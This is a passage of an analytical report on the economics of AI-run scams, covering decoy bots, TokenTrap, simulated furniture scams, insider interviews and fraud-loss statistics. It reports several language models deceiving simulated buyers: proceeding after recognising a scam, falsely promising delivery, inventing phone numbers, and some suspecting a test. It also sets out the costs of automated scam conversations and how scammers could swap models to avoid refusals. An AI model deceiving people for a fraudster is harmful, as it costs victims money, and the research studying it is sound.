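Satyam and colleagues did not recalculate the break-even share for this scammer, but it should rise. In the baseline game, the scammer gains about 53 points from an average genuine victim and loses about 32 on an average decoy. If those averages stayed the same, the scammer would break even when decoys made up 53/(53 + 32), or 62%, of the other parties. That is close to the full simulation's result, in which the scammer changes strategy as decoys become more common. If the loss per decoy fell to an eighth of its baseline value,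 the break-even share would be 93%, and if it fell to a hundredth, 99.4%.

### Exposing accounts instead of wasting time

Decoys do more damage to an automated scammer by exposing mule accounts than by prolonging conversations, because mule accounts stay scarce when conversation becomes cheap. Suppose a scam earns $2,000 from each victim and loses two cents on each decoy. It would take 100,000 decoys per paying victim to wipe out the profit. If each decoy also gets the bank to close a mule account that costs $500 to replace (an invented figure), four decoys per victim are enough. If only a third of the decoys succeed, it takes 12.

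Satyam and colleagues simulated whole campaigns in which the scammer started with 50 mule accounts and the defenders with 1,000 email identities. Whenever a decoy obtained payment details, the scammer lost an account. The scammer ran out of accounts before the defenders ran out of identities in all 16 runs.

Cheaper conversation made the accounts run out sooner. A scammer who paid an eighth of the normal cost per turn stayed longer with decoys and gave payment details to 32.1% of them, compared with 21.8% at the normal cost, so the campaign ended after 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying by the profit per conversation gives a total profit of about 21,800 points, compared with 22,200 at the normal cost. In this model, cheaper conversation made each conversation 37% more profitable but did not increase total profit.

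Scammers did much better when they contacted more people and the number of decoys stayed the same. With eight times as many contacts per decoy, the campaign lasted 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077, and total profit rose about sevenfold. Cheap conversation makes it easier to contact more people, so defenders would have to add decoys as fast as scammers add targets.

The model probably makes accounts too easy to destroy. In it, the scammer can't replace them and each disclosure removes one immediately, so at 1,000 contacts a day, all 50 are usually gone in less than a day. Real scammers can recruit more mules, and if they give the same account number to ten decoys, they lose only one account. Cryptocurrency wallets are even easier to replace, because anyone can create a new one for free.

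A real scammer would also be more careful about exposing accounts. The game doesn't count the loss of an exposed account during the conversation, so the scammer ignores that loss when deciding whether to share the details. This is why the scammer's average profit per conversation rose even when decoys became much better at imitating victims and obtained payment details 51.8% of the time instead of 22.9%.

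Scammers can also get better at spotting decoys. When the researchers made the signals perfectly revealing and left the decoys' imitation unchanged, disclosure fell to 2.4%. They conclude that defenders win if both sides improve at the same pace, but on the path they label "equal pace", the defenders' setting is always ahead. For example, it is 0.5 when the scammer's is 0.25. The two settings also measure different things, so equal numbers wouldn't necessarily mean equal effort.

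Some decoys already try to get scammers to reveal several payment methods. Spokoyny and colleagues built a research system that can invent obstacles, such as not owning an Android phone, and that suggests another messaging app if the scammer proposes one it can't use. They want to identify the apps and payment details that different groups of scammers use.

### Giving the scammer's software useless work

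Defenders could also try to make each turn of conversation more expensive. *Your Token Is Gone*, published in October 2026, presents TokenTrap, a system that gives suspected scam software harmless work that it can never finish. The test task involved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unproved at the time. TokenTrap uses the visible messages to guess how the software is organised, then chooses a matching version of the task. It guessed correctly for 257 of 300 test prompts.

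A single ordinary reply used 536 tokens. The table compares 50 rounds of TokenTrap with 50 rounds of generic requests to continue, which sent the model the full conversation history each time.

| Design of the target software | Tokens with TokenTrap | Tokens with generic requests |
|---|---|---|
| One model that revises its own work | 1,333,546 | 1,310,624 |
| A supervisor with workers and an auditor | 866,520 | 1,297,106 |
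| A group of equals that must agree | 304,447 | 1,317,531 |

The paper's headline figure, that TokenTrap multiplies token use by up to 2,487, compares 50 rounds with one reply. Simply keeping the conversation going used about as many tokens as the special task in the first design, and considerably more in the other two.

A scammer could avoid most of this cost by limiting how long the software runs. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, the longest run would cost $1.33, but its first five rounds used only 6,976 tokens, which would cost less than a cent. The experiment's software also never accepted its own answers. When the researchers let it approve an answer, it stopped within about two rounds and used roughly 99% fewer tokens.

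All these runs used one small model on a single graphics card, and none involved a real scam system. The paper states that it has not shown any fall in successful scams. A romance scammer also has little reason to let the software work on mathematics for 50 rounds.

### Decoys already in use

Simple decoys predate today's language models. *Send to which account?* mentions Re:Scam, which answered scam emails from fixed templates, and Lenny, which stalled callers with recorded clips. *AI Aunty* describes a more recent Singaporean government prototype that keeps phone scammers talking. The prototype targets scammers who impersonate officials and take an average of $116,534 per case. One such payment would cover more than 5,800 failed attempts at $20 each, so wasting scammers' time is unlikely to make these scams unprofitable on its own.

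The Australian company Apate runs decoys on a much larger scale. Its founder, Dali Kaafar, describes them as a "perfect victim" in Marketplace's *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers*. According to company figures in Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, the decoys had held 2.5 million conversations and wasted 17 years of scammers' time by October 2026, an average of about three and a half minutes per conversation. Seventeen years is only about 149,000 hours, or three months' work for a compound of 300 people who each work 2,000 hours a year.

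The telecom company TPG sends suspicious calls to Apate's bots instead of to its customers. GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025), a case study from the mobile industry's trade association, reports that a pilot diverted over 280,000 calls and wasted more than 100 days of scammers' time. The longest call lasted 54 minutes, but the average works out to about 31 seconds. The case study also claims that the pilot prevented more than $7.6 million in losses.

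Such figures are estimates. In *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*, Australia's Economic Accelerator, a government programme that funded Apate, describes how the company arrives at a similar figure. Kaafar combines 600 hours of diverted time per month with an average loss of A$2,365 per scam to claim over A$1.7 million in prevented losses. That would require scammers to find a new victim about every 50 minutes they spend talking, and few scammers with that success rate would need to worry about wasted conversations.

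TPG could also have protected the same customers by blocking the calls. Unlike blocking, the decoys waste scammers' time and collect information, and the information is probably more valuable. Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) operates 10,000 voice bots and 2,500 message bots with Apate, according to Asian Banking & Finance's *CBA deploys AI bot army to study scam attacks*. In the same article, James Roberts, the bank's head of group fraud, says information from one call might allow the bank to block ten other scam attempts. CommBank (2025) says it uses the information from the bots in near real time.

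There is no good independent evidence that decoys have reduced losses. CommBank (2026) reports that customer fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, but it credits AI in general and lists Apate as one of several uses. Finextra's *CommBank reports 76% drop in scam losses* gives a larger fall, but the bank was also introducing other protections. Before CommBank announced its partnership with Apate, its scam losses had already halved in a year. The Paypers' *Anti-scam measures cut scam losses for CommBank customers in half* describes other measures from that time, including a check of payment recipients' names, which the bank says stopped more than $40 million in scam payments.

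A bank could test the value of decoys from its own records by counting the mule accounts that decoys found before any victim reported them, and adding up the payments it then stopped from reaching those accounts. A large total would show that the decoys protect customers even if they never waste much of a scammer's time.

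## Whether models are already cheaper than scam workers

The worked examples used a cost of two cents per conversation for a model. For short scams, that figure is, if anything, too high. Squire had ten current models run a marketplace scam from the first message to the payment, and the cheapest cost about a tenth of a cent per payment. The comparison is less clear for long scams. In late 2024 and 2025, insiders from scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model. Both findings can be right, because it takes a few minutes to talk someone into paying a delivery fee and weeks to build a fake romance.

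### A scam that takes three turns

Squire gave each model the part of the seller in the $70 furniture scam. The instructions described the arrangement plainly, without the word "scam" or any trick for getting around the models' safety training. If the buyer hesitated, the seller could ask for $35 now and $35 on delivery. The same model played the buyer, but neither side had access to the other's instructions.

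There were four kinds of buyer. All of them wanted the furniture and would pay for delivery, but they needed different amounts of reassurance:

- The credulous buyer only needed to know where to send the money.
- The progressive buyer also wanted a delivery date and terms that stayed the same.
- The cautious buyer disliked paying in advance, but would accept a split payment or a firm delivery time.
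- The guarded buyer wanted evidence of a real person who could be found again, such as a phone number.

Each model had 30 conversations with each buyer, for a total of 1,200. Of these, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer sending money, usually by the third turn. The table shows the results for each model's 120 conversations. Some of the costs are upper limits because the day's bill also covered pilot runs.

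| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery | Cost per conversation | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 104 | 2 | 0.1¢ | 0.1¢ |
| GLM | 0 | 102 | 10 | 0.4¢ | 0.4¢ |
| Kimi | 13 | 99 | 4 | 3.2¢ | 3.8¢ |
| Nemotron | 0 | 92 | 1 | 0.2¢ | 0.3¢ |
| GPT | 0 | 90 | 29 | 4.1¢ | 5.4¢ |
| Qwen | 0 | 89 | 12 | 0.3¢ | 0.4¢ |
| Sonnet | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1.7¢ | 2.6¢ |
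| Muse | 55 | 58 | 1 | 1.6¢ | 3.4¢ |
| Opus | 7 | 25 | 88 | 2.8¢ | 13.3¢ |
| Grok | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0.8¢ | no payments |

The average cost was about 2.5 cents per payment. Squire's text presents each model's cost as what a scammer would pay for the seller's side, but the underlying charges also cover the buyer's side, so a scammer with real buyers would pay less.

When the model complied, the first three buyers paid 87% to 92% of the time, and the guarded buyer paid 21% of the time. Some sellers persuaded the guarded buyer to pay by inventing an identity. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. Every number the models invented was in the 555 range that films use for fictional numbers. A real buyer who called one would have discovered the lie, so a real scammer would need a working number and someone to answer it.

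Some models recognised the scam and went ahead anyway. In 472 conversations, the seller described the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of those the buyer still paid. In one case, Sonnet wrote "I do intend to deliver" in its reasoning, though there was no furniture. More reasoning did not stop the scams either. When Squire ran 40 more conversations with GPT set to think harder, the three easier buyers paid every time.

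Two human coders checked the labels. The first agreed with the automated labels on the outcome of 92 of 100 conversations, and Squire used the disagreements to improve the rules. The second coder then applied the final rules to 30 of the same conversations and agreed with the first on all of them.

### What refusal costs the scammer

A model that won't take the money still uses tokens, so its reluctance shows up in the cost of each payment:

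cost per payment = cost per conversation / share of conversations that end in payment

An Opus conversation cost less than one with Kimi or GPT, but only 25 of the 120 Opus conversations brought in any money, so each payment cost 13.3 cents. Opus's reluctance accounts for about ten cents of that, since each payment would have cost 3.2 cents if Opus had collected payments as often as DeepSeek.

Ten cents hardly matters when a payment is worth $70, but missed payments matter much more. From the same mix of buyers, DeepSeek collected 79 more payments than Opus, which would be worth $2,765 even if every buyer sent only $35. A scammer can avoid this loss by using a different model, since Squire found no safety behaviour in four of the ten models and very little in Kimi. Refusals therefore make the scam expensive only if every model that is good enough to run it refuses. Grok turned down all 120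 conversations, nearly always in its first message, at a cost of less than a cent each, so trying Grok first and then switching would add almost nothing to a scammer's costs.

Warnings could hurt a scammer more. In 55 conversations, Muse stopped selling and gave the buyer safety advice. A real buyer might then report the account. In the earlier example of exposure costs, one report did $1,000 of damage. If one warned buyer in 100 made a report, each warning would cost the scammer $10 on average, about 600 times the price of the conversation.

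Sonnet, GPT and Opus protected many buyers less visibly, by agreeing to payment on delivery. The chat then looks like an ordinary sale, but the scammer earns nothing from it. Someone running thousands of conversations might take a while to work out why so little money was coming in.

Squire also found signs that the models suspected a test in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning. Most of these conversations involved Opus or Kimi, and Opus sometimes cited the seller's payment address, which used the domain example.com. The models that suspected a test were mostly ones that did not go along with the scam, so the results may slightly overstate how often models would protect a real buyer.

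### Why the savings don't depend on gullible buyers

Squire's buyers were models instructed to pay once someone met their conditions, so every one of them was a viable target. Their instructions also mentioned a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative. Since the same model played both parts, a high payment rate could come from a persuasive seller or an easily persuaded buyer. Some of the behaviour was also plainly unlike a person's. One buyer treated a warning from Muse as an attempt to hijack its instructions, ignored it and paid.

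So the 61% figure is weak evidence of how many people would pay, but the cost comparison holds even at a far lower rate. At the average of 1.5 cents per conversation, one $70 payment covers more than 4,600 conversations. If only one buyer in 1,000 paid, the conversations would cost $15 for each $70 payment.

Human workers would struggle to match this, even without wages. A worker who spends five minutes on each chat and works 16 hours a day for 30 days would complete 5,760 chats. Automating them would cost $87 at the study's average price and a little over $4 with DeepSeek, which would hardly cover the worker's food for the month.

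Other expenses already matter more than conversation in the furniture scam. Squire left out the costs of creating the account, posting the advert, keeping both online and moving the money. Even a cheap account can add two cents to each conversation, more than the average conversation itself costs. Further cuts in model prices would therefore make little difference to this scam.

### What insiders say about cost

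Gressel and colleagues started asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said that people in their operation used ChatGPT every day. Workers use it to translate messages, draft replies and improve the tone of text they have written themselves. Thirty of the 34 mentioned instructions to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides the user's location.

Automation beyond this was much less common. Fewer than 35% of these insiders described experiments such as using a model to vary the opening message or to help one worker answer several targets at once. The researchers had reports of models automating the contact stage, but none of a model running the whole trust-building stage or an entire scam. Insiders said the main reason was cost. It seems less likely that models lacked the skill, since one won more trust than trained human partners in the researchers' own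 week-long experiment.

The insiders' cost comparison is limited evidence. Gressel and colleagues give no figures for either side. Most of the 145 insiders they interviewed across the study were low-level workers, who may never have seen the accounts. The researchers also found people through charities and survivor networks, and a fully automated operation would have no trafficked workers for those networks to help. These interviews can show that many compounds still depend on people, but they would probably miss a small group that doesn't.

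Automation may also look expensive compared with the way workers use ChatGPT. A person copying text into an ordinary chatbot account pays a flat fee or nothing, while software that holds conversations usually connects through an API, where the provider charges for every token. A syndicate can therefore get much of the benefit of a model almost for free, as long as it keeps someone to copy and paste.

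### The price of a month of messages

Most of the cost of a long chat comes from the model rereading its instructions, backstory, notes on earlier days and recent messages before each reply. The estimate below covers a busy chat, in which the model sends 40 messages a day, and a quiet one, in which it sends six. The busy rate is the middle of the 30 to 50 turns a day that Gressel and colleagues used to generate example romance-baiting chats. The quiet rate is close to the 44 messages over 7.8 days that Spokoyny and colleagues recorded when real scammers wrote to their decoys.

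| | Busy chat | Quiet chat |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and backstory | 1,500 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
| Notes on earlier days, on average | 1,500 tokens | 1,500 tokens |
| Recent messages, at about 20 words each | 1,600 tokens | 700 tokens |
| Total, doubled to cover note-taking and checks | 9,200 tokens | 7,400 tokens |
| Messages the model sends in 30 days | 1,200 | 180 |
| Tokens in 30 days | 11 million | 1.3 million |

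The first two rows and the doubling are guesses. The message length is based on Gressel and colleagues' instructions to their model, which was also given the last 20 messages from earlier days.

Squire's charges can be used to estimate this cost at late-2026 prices. Judging by the published instructions, one furniture conversation of six short messages took about 5,000 tokens. A busy month of a romance scam would therefore use as many tokens as about 2,200 furniture conversations, and a quiet month as many as about 270.

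| Model | One busy chat for a month | One quiet chat for a month | 100 quiet chats for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $1.70 | $0.20 | $20 |
| GLM | $8.50 | $1.00 | $100 |
| Sonnet | $37 | $4.50 | $450 |
| GPT | $89 | $11 | $1,080 |

These figures are probably too high for text alone. They scale up the cost of writing along with the cost of reading, although replies in a romance are no longer than those in a furniture sale. Providers also often discount text that the model has just processed. But the estimate leaves out the cost of photos, voice messages, video calls and the engineer who keeps the software running.

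Even the most expensive of these chats costs little compared with what romance-baiting brings in. But if only one target in 100 paid $5,000, the scam would lose money with GPT, which would cost $8,900 for a month of busy chats with all 100, and make money with DeepSeek, which would cost $170.

### What a worker costs

AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes how Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficking survivor, chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift while posing as a Singaporean woman named Ella. His instructions were to make each one fall in love within four days. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month.

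Wu (2025), in *Inside the compounds of Asia’s $10 billion scam industry*, reports 16-hour working days. Over 30 such days, 50,000 targets is one every 35 seconds, so most of them can have received little more than an opening message. Keeping up 100 quiet chats at six messages a day each is more manageable, since it takes 600 messages a day, or one every minute and a half. Sending each of those 100 people 40 messages a day would leave only 14 seconds per message, which nobody could manage without heavy automation.

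The last column of the table is therefore roughly what it would cost to replace one worker. If that worker costs the syndicate $300 a month (an invented figure), Sonnet and GPT cost more than the worker, while GLM and DeepSeek cost much less. At $2 an hour, the wage in the first section's invented funnel, the worker would cost $960 a month and only GPT would cost more.

The cost of a scam worker is hard to estimate because so little of it is wages. A compound has to recruit, house, feed and guard its workers, and its managers arrange protection from local authorities. The compound then takes some of the money back from the workers. One insider told Gressel and colleagues about a charge for "breathing seaside air". OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably operating around Poipet in Cambodia, whose job adverts promised flights, meals, accommodation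 and work permits. The network also kept records of its workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines.

The insiders may well have been right about the models they knew. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, 100 quiet chats would cost about $400 a month, which could easily be more than a captive worker costs. The insiders also described strict instructions from their bosses to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, which ruled out three of the four cheapest models in Squire's study. The fourth, Nvidia's Nemotron, would cost about $60 a month for the same 100 chats, estimated the same way.

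A syndicate that already has a compound has paid for the building and the recruitment, and because the people inside cannot leave, keeping them at work costs little more than food and guards. A newcomer would have to pay for all of it. Automation should therefore appeal more to small groups that never had a compound and to syndicates that have just lost one in a raid. Gressel and colleagues likewise expect police pressure on compounds to speed up the shift to automation.

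### How far scammers have automated

In most confirmed cases of AI use, human scammers use models as tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the malicious users the company banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing ways of working, rather than designing new ones around it. One was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's case study *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar networks, probably from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and messages to victims.

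The Poipet network, which OpenAI described in July 2026, still worked this way. Its members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, invent people and forge documents. They also used it for office work, such as translating conversations between staff. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' own messages that they may have been in touch with hundreds of targets. That is not a count of victims, and the company could not verify mentions of people who had lost thousands of dollars.

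Specialised software goes somewhat further. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for the nonprofit C4ADS, examined tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they had used. One program, SCRM Champion, brings chats from 15 platforms into a single window, generates automatic replies and lets one scammer pass a target to another. Another, KT Smart Translation, works in more than 100 languages and includes a role-playing chatbot based on GPT-4, which could help a worker pose as an expert in an unfamiliar trade. According to AP, which worked with C4ADS, scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars.

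The same suppliers also sold software for controlling staff. CloudSeven takes random screenshots of workers' desktops, records their hours and produces AI-written reports on their behaviour. A syndicate would have little use for this if models handled the conversations. With such products, AI can make human workers more productive and easier to control without replacing them.

The nearest thing to an automated romance scam is a fake dating agency that targeted men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls it "semi-automated" because its operators combined an AI chatbot with prompts they typed by hand, and describes the combination as unusual. The agency probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Sophia's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). A scam can evidently make money with a chatbot doing part of the work, but we can't tell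 from these figures how much the chatbot did.

| Use of the model | Who writes to the target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Translating, polishing and drafting | A worker, who copies the text | All 34 insiders; the Poipet network |
| Automatic replies under supervision | Software and workers | SCRM Champion; the Indonesian dating scam |
| A complete short scam | The model | Squire's simulations |
| A complete long scam | The model | Gressel and colleagues had no reports of one |

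OpenAI can see people typing scam messages into ChatGPT, but it can't see what someone does with an open model on rented computers. Running an open model is the cheapest way to automate a scam and one of the hardest to detect, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it first appears.

The construction in Myanmar is stronger evidence that syndicates still expect to need workers. Satellite images that AP reviewed show at least 25 new compounds since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025. Syndicates would be unlikely to build so many if they expected to manage without workers soon. Some of the sites may replace ones that the authorities closed, but syndicates that replace them are still choosing to rely on people.

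Scammers can cut their costs by automating only part of a worker's job. Suppose a worker costs $600 a month and can keep 30 chats going, so a failed attempt lasting a month costs $20. If translation and drafted replies let the same person handle 100 chats, a failed attempt costs $6. In the worked example, this raises the number of victims from five to about 16.

### What the loss figures for 2025 can show

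Americans reported losing more to fraud in 2025 than in any earlier year, but AI may not be the reason. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints with losses totalling $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects fraud reports from consumers and other organisations, counted $15.9 billion in losses. Adding the two totals could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

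Reported fraud losses were rising before scammers had chatbots. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* puts the FTC's 2025 figure at about five times the 2020 one, which implies losses of roughly $3.2 billion in 2020. Di Girolamo gives $5.9 billion for 2021 and $12.5 billion for 2024. Reported losses therefore grew by more than 80% in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, then by an average of 28% a year through 2024 and by 27% in 2025. Growth hasn't sped up as models have improved, although it might have slowed without them.

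The number of people reporting also changes. Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026) gives about 3 million fraud reports for 2025, up from 2.6 million the year before. Losses per report rose by only about 10%, so more than half of the growth in losses came from additional reports. Some of those may reflect wider coverage, since the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) announced several new contributors to the database in autumn 2025 alone, including the retailer Lowe's and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.

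The increase in 2024 looked different. Finextra's *US consumer fraud losses reach $12.5 billion in 2024* notes that the number of reports stayed about the same, while the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose by double digits from 27%. That could mean that scammers had become more persuasive, or that people who saw through scams had stopped reporting them.

Most fraud losses go unreported. AP cites an FTC estimate that fraud cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. If actual losses had stayed at $200 billion and the share that people reported had risen from 6.3% to 8%, the official figure would still have risen from $12.5 billion to $15.9 billion.

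A few very large losses also raise the totals considerably. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official attributes part of the increase to a sharp rise in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Age matters too, because older people tend to have more savings to lose. AARP reports that people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion in the FBI's figures, about 60% more than the year before. That rise accounts for about two-thirds of the total increase in losses the FBI recorded.

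Automated conversation should have its clearest effect on scams that take small sums, which barely affect the totals. If models had tricked a million more Americans into paying a $70 delivery fee, and every victim had reported it, the FTC's total for reported losses would have risen by only 0.4%. The FBI's IC3 lists losses of $503 million for goods and payments that never arrived, compared with $8.6 billion for investment fraud. A count of people who lost less than $100 would be a better way to look for the effect, though such people seldom report their losses.

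The FBI's 2025 figures also include its first count of complaints that mention AI. It recorded 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, and the bureau says these figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

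Complaint figures probably miss a great deal of AI use, because victims can report only what they noticed. Someone who received fluent messages for two months cannot tell whether a worker wrote them, translated them with ChatGPT or left the whole conversation to a program. But some complaints may mention AI for reasons unrelated to how the scammer worked, such as a fake investment in an "AI trading" scheme. Even a perfect count would include losses that would have happened without AI, since a compound that now drafts its messages with ChatGPT was already defrauding people when its workers wrote every message themselves.

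## How many targets reply, stay and pay

A scammer earns nothing from a cheap conversation if the target never answers, loses interest or refuses to pay. The worked examples assumed values for how often targets reply, stay and pay. Researchers have measured some of these rates, but no published study appears to follow one group of people from a first message through a conversation to a payment. The available numbers come from different scams and different years, and most of the recent ones measure how scammers treat fake targets.

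### From a message to a reply

The best count of responses to mass email dates from 2008 and covers emails that involved no conversation. Storm, a network of infected computers, was sending spam that advertised an online pharmacy. Researchers who had infiltrated the network changed the links in some of the emails to point to a harmless copy of the pharmacy's site. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that tricked people into installing malware, and the researchers replaced that malware with a harmless program.

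| | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 (1 in 33,000 emails) | 3,827 (1 in 22,000 emails) |
| Visitors who tried to buy or ran the program | 28 (0.27%) | 316 (8.3%) |
| Emails per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 |

In a third campaign, for April Fools' Day, 8.3% of visitors also ran the program. Visitors were therefore about 30 times as likely to run a free program as to try to buy something.

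The rate at the first step looks tiny partly because most of the emails never reached anyone. Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of them, and spam filters caught many of those. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail delivered about one in 15,000 pharmacy emails to the inbox. Nobody could count the emails that real users saw, so the share of readers who clicked is unknown.

For text messages, even the number sent is unknown. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) analyses texts that people forwarded to 7726, a number for reporting spam. "Wrong number" messages were the most reported type of scam, with 34,863 that contained no link. But people who take such a text for an honest mistake are the most likely to reply, and they have no reason to report it. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that begin with a text, found 600 identical messages in its largest group of opening texts.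 Scammers evidently send these texts in bulk, but only they know how many people answered.

Surveys give much higher reply rates because they count people instead of messages. In *International Students and Scams* (2025), 21 of 48 students had at some time replied to a scam email or message and stopped when they recognised the scam. If each student had received 500 such messages (an invented figure) and those 21 had answered one each, about 0.09% of the messages would have received a reply.

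AP's account of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficking survivor who posed as Ella, allows a rough estimate for romance-baiting. The estimate assumes that the 50,000 targets in his records for one month were all his own. If he talked to the same 100 people on every shift, he was in conversation with about 0.2% of the targets. If he talked to 100 new people on each of 30 shifts, the share was about 6%. Both figures are far above the click rate for Storm's emails.

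### How scammers treat people who answer

Decoys provide much better data on the next steps, but only on the scammer's side. For *Scambaiter* (2014), Park, Jones and colleagues advertised phones, computers, jewellery and car parts on Craigslist in 2013 for slightly more than they cost new, so that hardly anyone but a scammer would reply. They received 13,215 scam replies in about three months. Their software answered 8,048 of these, and only 1,626 scammers wrote back.

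The scammers dropped four out of five people who answered their first messages. Many of those messages were automated, so the scammers may have attracted more replies than they had staff to handle. If so, cheap automated conversation would have let them pursue thousands more leads at once. But they may also have recognised some of the decoys. They quickly abandoned many of the email accounts they wrote from, but that probably doesn't fully explain the dropped conversations, because most of the first messages gave a different, longer-lived address for replies.

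*Send to which account?* describes the deployment that Satyam and colleagues used to set some of the values in their game. Over five months, the deployment used ten invented identities to email 2,638 addresses known to belong to scammers, with a ChatGPT model writing most of the messages. Of these addresses, 1,285 (48.7%) replied. About half of the silent addresses were already dead, so roughly two-thirds of the live ones must have replied. In 466 conversations, the scammer gave details of an account for receiving money.

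The study's counts are slightly inconsistent. Its 31.7% disclosure rate among scammers who answered implies 1,468 answers, but another passage gives 509 disclosures in 1,599 conversations. The share who answered is therefore between 49% and 61%, and about a third of those revealed an account, whichever count is used.

Half of these email scammers who gave account details did so within eight messages and 3.3 days. Scammers who wrote to Spokoyny and colleagues' decoy personas on social media took about 70 messages. During that study, which ran for seven weeks in summer 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted 37 personas, an average of at least 2.6 new accounts per persona per day.

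The researchers talked to 568 of these accounts and analysed 765 conversations of at least ten turns. Scammers asked to move to another messaging app in 63% of them, and a third moved to WhatsApp. The typical conversation that moved lasted 55 to 73 messages, depending on where it started, compared with about 20 for those that stayed. Scammers revealed a link, an account or some other useful detail in 37% of the conversations that moved, compared with 17% of all conversations. Moving probably doesn't cause all of this difference, since a scammer who has lost interest is unlikely to suggest WhatsApp.

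| Source | What the scammer did | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Wrote again after a decoy seller replied | 20% |
| *Send to which account?* | Answered a decoy's first email | 49–61% |
| *Send to which account?* | Gave account details after answering | 32–36% |
| Spokoyny and colleagues | Asked to move to another app | 63% |
| *Anansi* | Moved from text to Telegram or WhatsApp | 89% (347 of 388) |

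Newer data gives similar results. SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* reports on an August 2026 talk by Ariana Mirian about more than 1,000 scam conversations, which lasted seven or eight days on average. In about two-thirds of them the scammer wanted to change platforms, usually after about 25 exchanges, and the request for money came after about 60. This is not independent confirmation, because Mirian, Vogler and Spokoyny founded BeeSafe AI to sell such a system, and two of them led the 2025 study.

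Mirian also said that most of the scammers still seemed to be human. The article doesn't explain how Mirian could tell, but the scammers' behaviour in the 2025 study fits that of people worried about wasting their time. Most conversations included questions that tested whether the target was genuine, and in 20% the scammer asked for a selfie. Some scammers used "alaye", a codeword that Nigerian scammers use to recognise each other and avoid wasting time on one another.

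Some scammers also probably used simple automation to send many of the fastest replies in the email deployment. Of all the scammers' replies, 12.4% arrived within a minute, but only 1.3% took between one and five minutes. People typing their own emails would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

### Why the payment rate is missing

None of these figures show how many real people stay in a conversation or pay, because decoys always have time to talk and never send money. Decoy data is mainly useful for estimating C, the cost of a failed attempt, because it shows how much work scammers put into people who will never pay. It gives no estimate of d, the victim density.

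Real scam conversations are hard to obtain. Spokoyny and colleagues knew of no collection of transcripts, public or private. Scambaiters publish videos, but mostly of short scams that suit the format. Interviews with victims cover people who lost money and leave out those who stopped replying before they paid. Researchers could not measure payments directly without defrauding people.

No single company can easily follow a fraud from first message to payment. A social network can count the first messages, but the conversation then moves to an encrypted app, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange sees only the payment. Investigators could connect all three stages using records seized from a compound, if they found both the chat logs and the accounts.

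Two published percentages don't measure how many targets pay. *Send to which account?* cites FTC data showing that 38% of people who reported fraud in 2024 had lost money, but people who lose money have more reason to report it, and most who ignore a scam never tell anyone. The other percentage, 53.4%, is the share of genuine victims who pay in Satyam and colleagues' game, and it results from the researchers' assumptions. Squire's simulated buyers can't show how many real targets pay either, because they had instructions to pay.

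### A week with a person and a model

Scammers who switch to cheaper automated conversation could lose victims if a model persuades fewer people than a human scammer does. Gressel and colleagues tested whether this happens at the trust-building stage. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked each one to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a person and the other was a language model.

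The researchers recruited 36 people from the first author's university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. They had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, using only text.

The human partners also came from the university and had six hours of training. They and the model followed similar seven-day plans based on scammers' playbooks, though all the conversations were platonic. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the software around it imitated the timing and small mistakes of ordinary texting. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

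Afterwards the volunteers rated how much they trusted each partner, and the model scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time.

| Measure | p-value for the gap in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | 0.020 |
| Reliability | 0.076 |
| Trust in online communication | 0.085 |
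| Overall trust | 0.007 |

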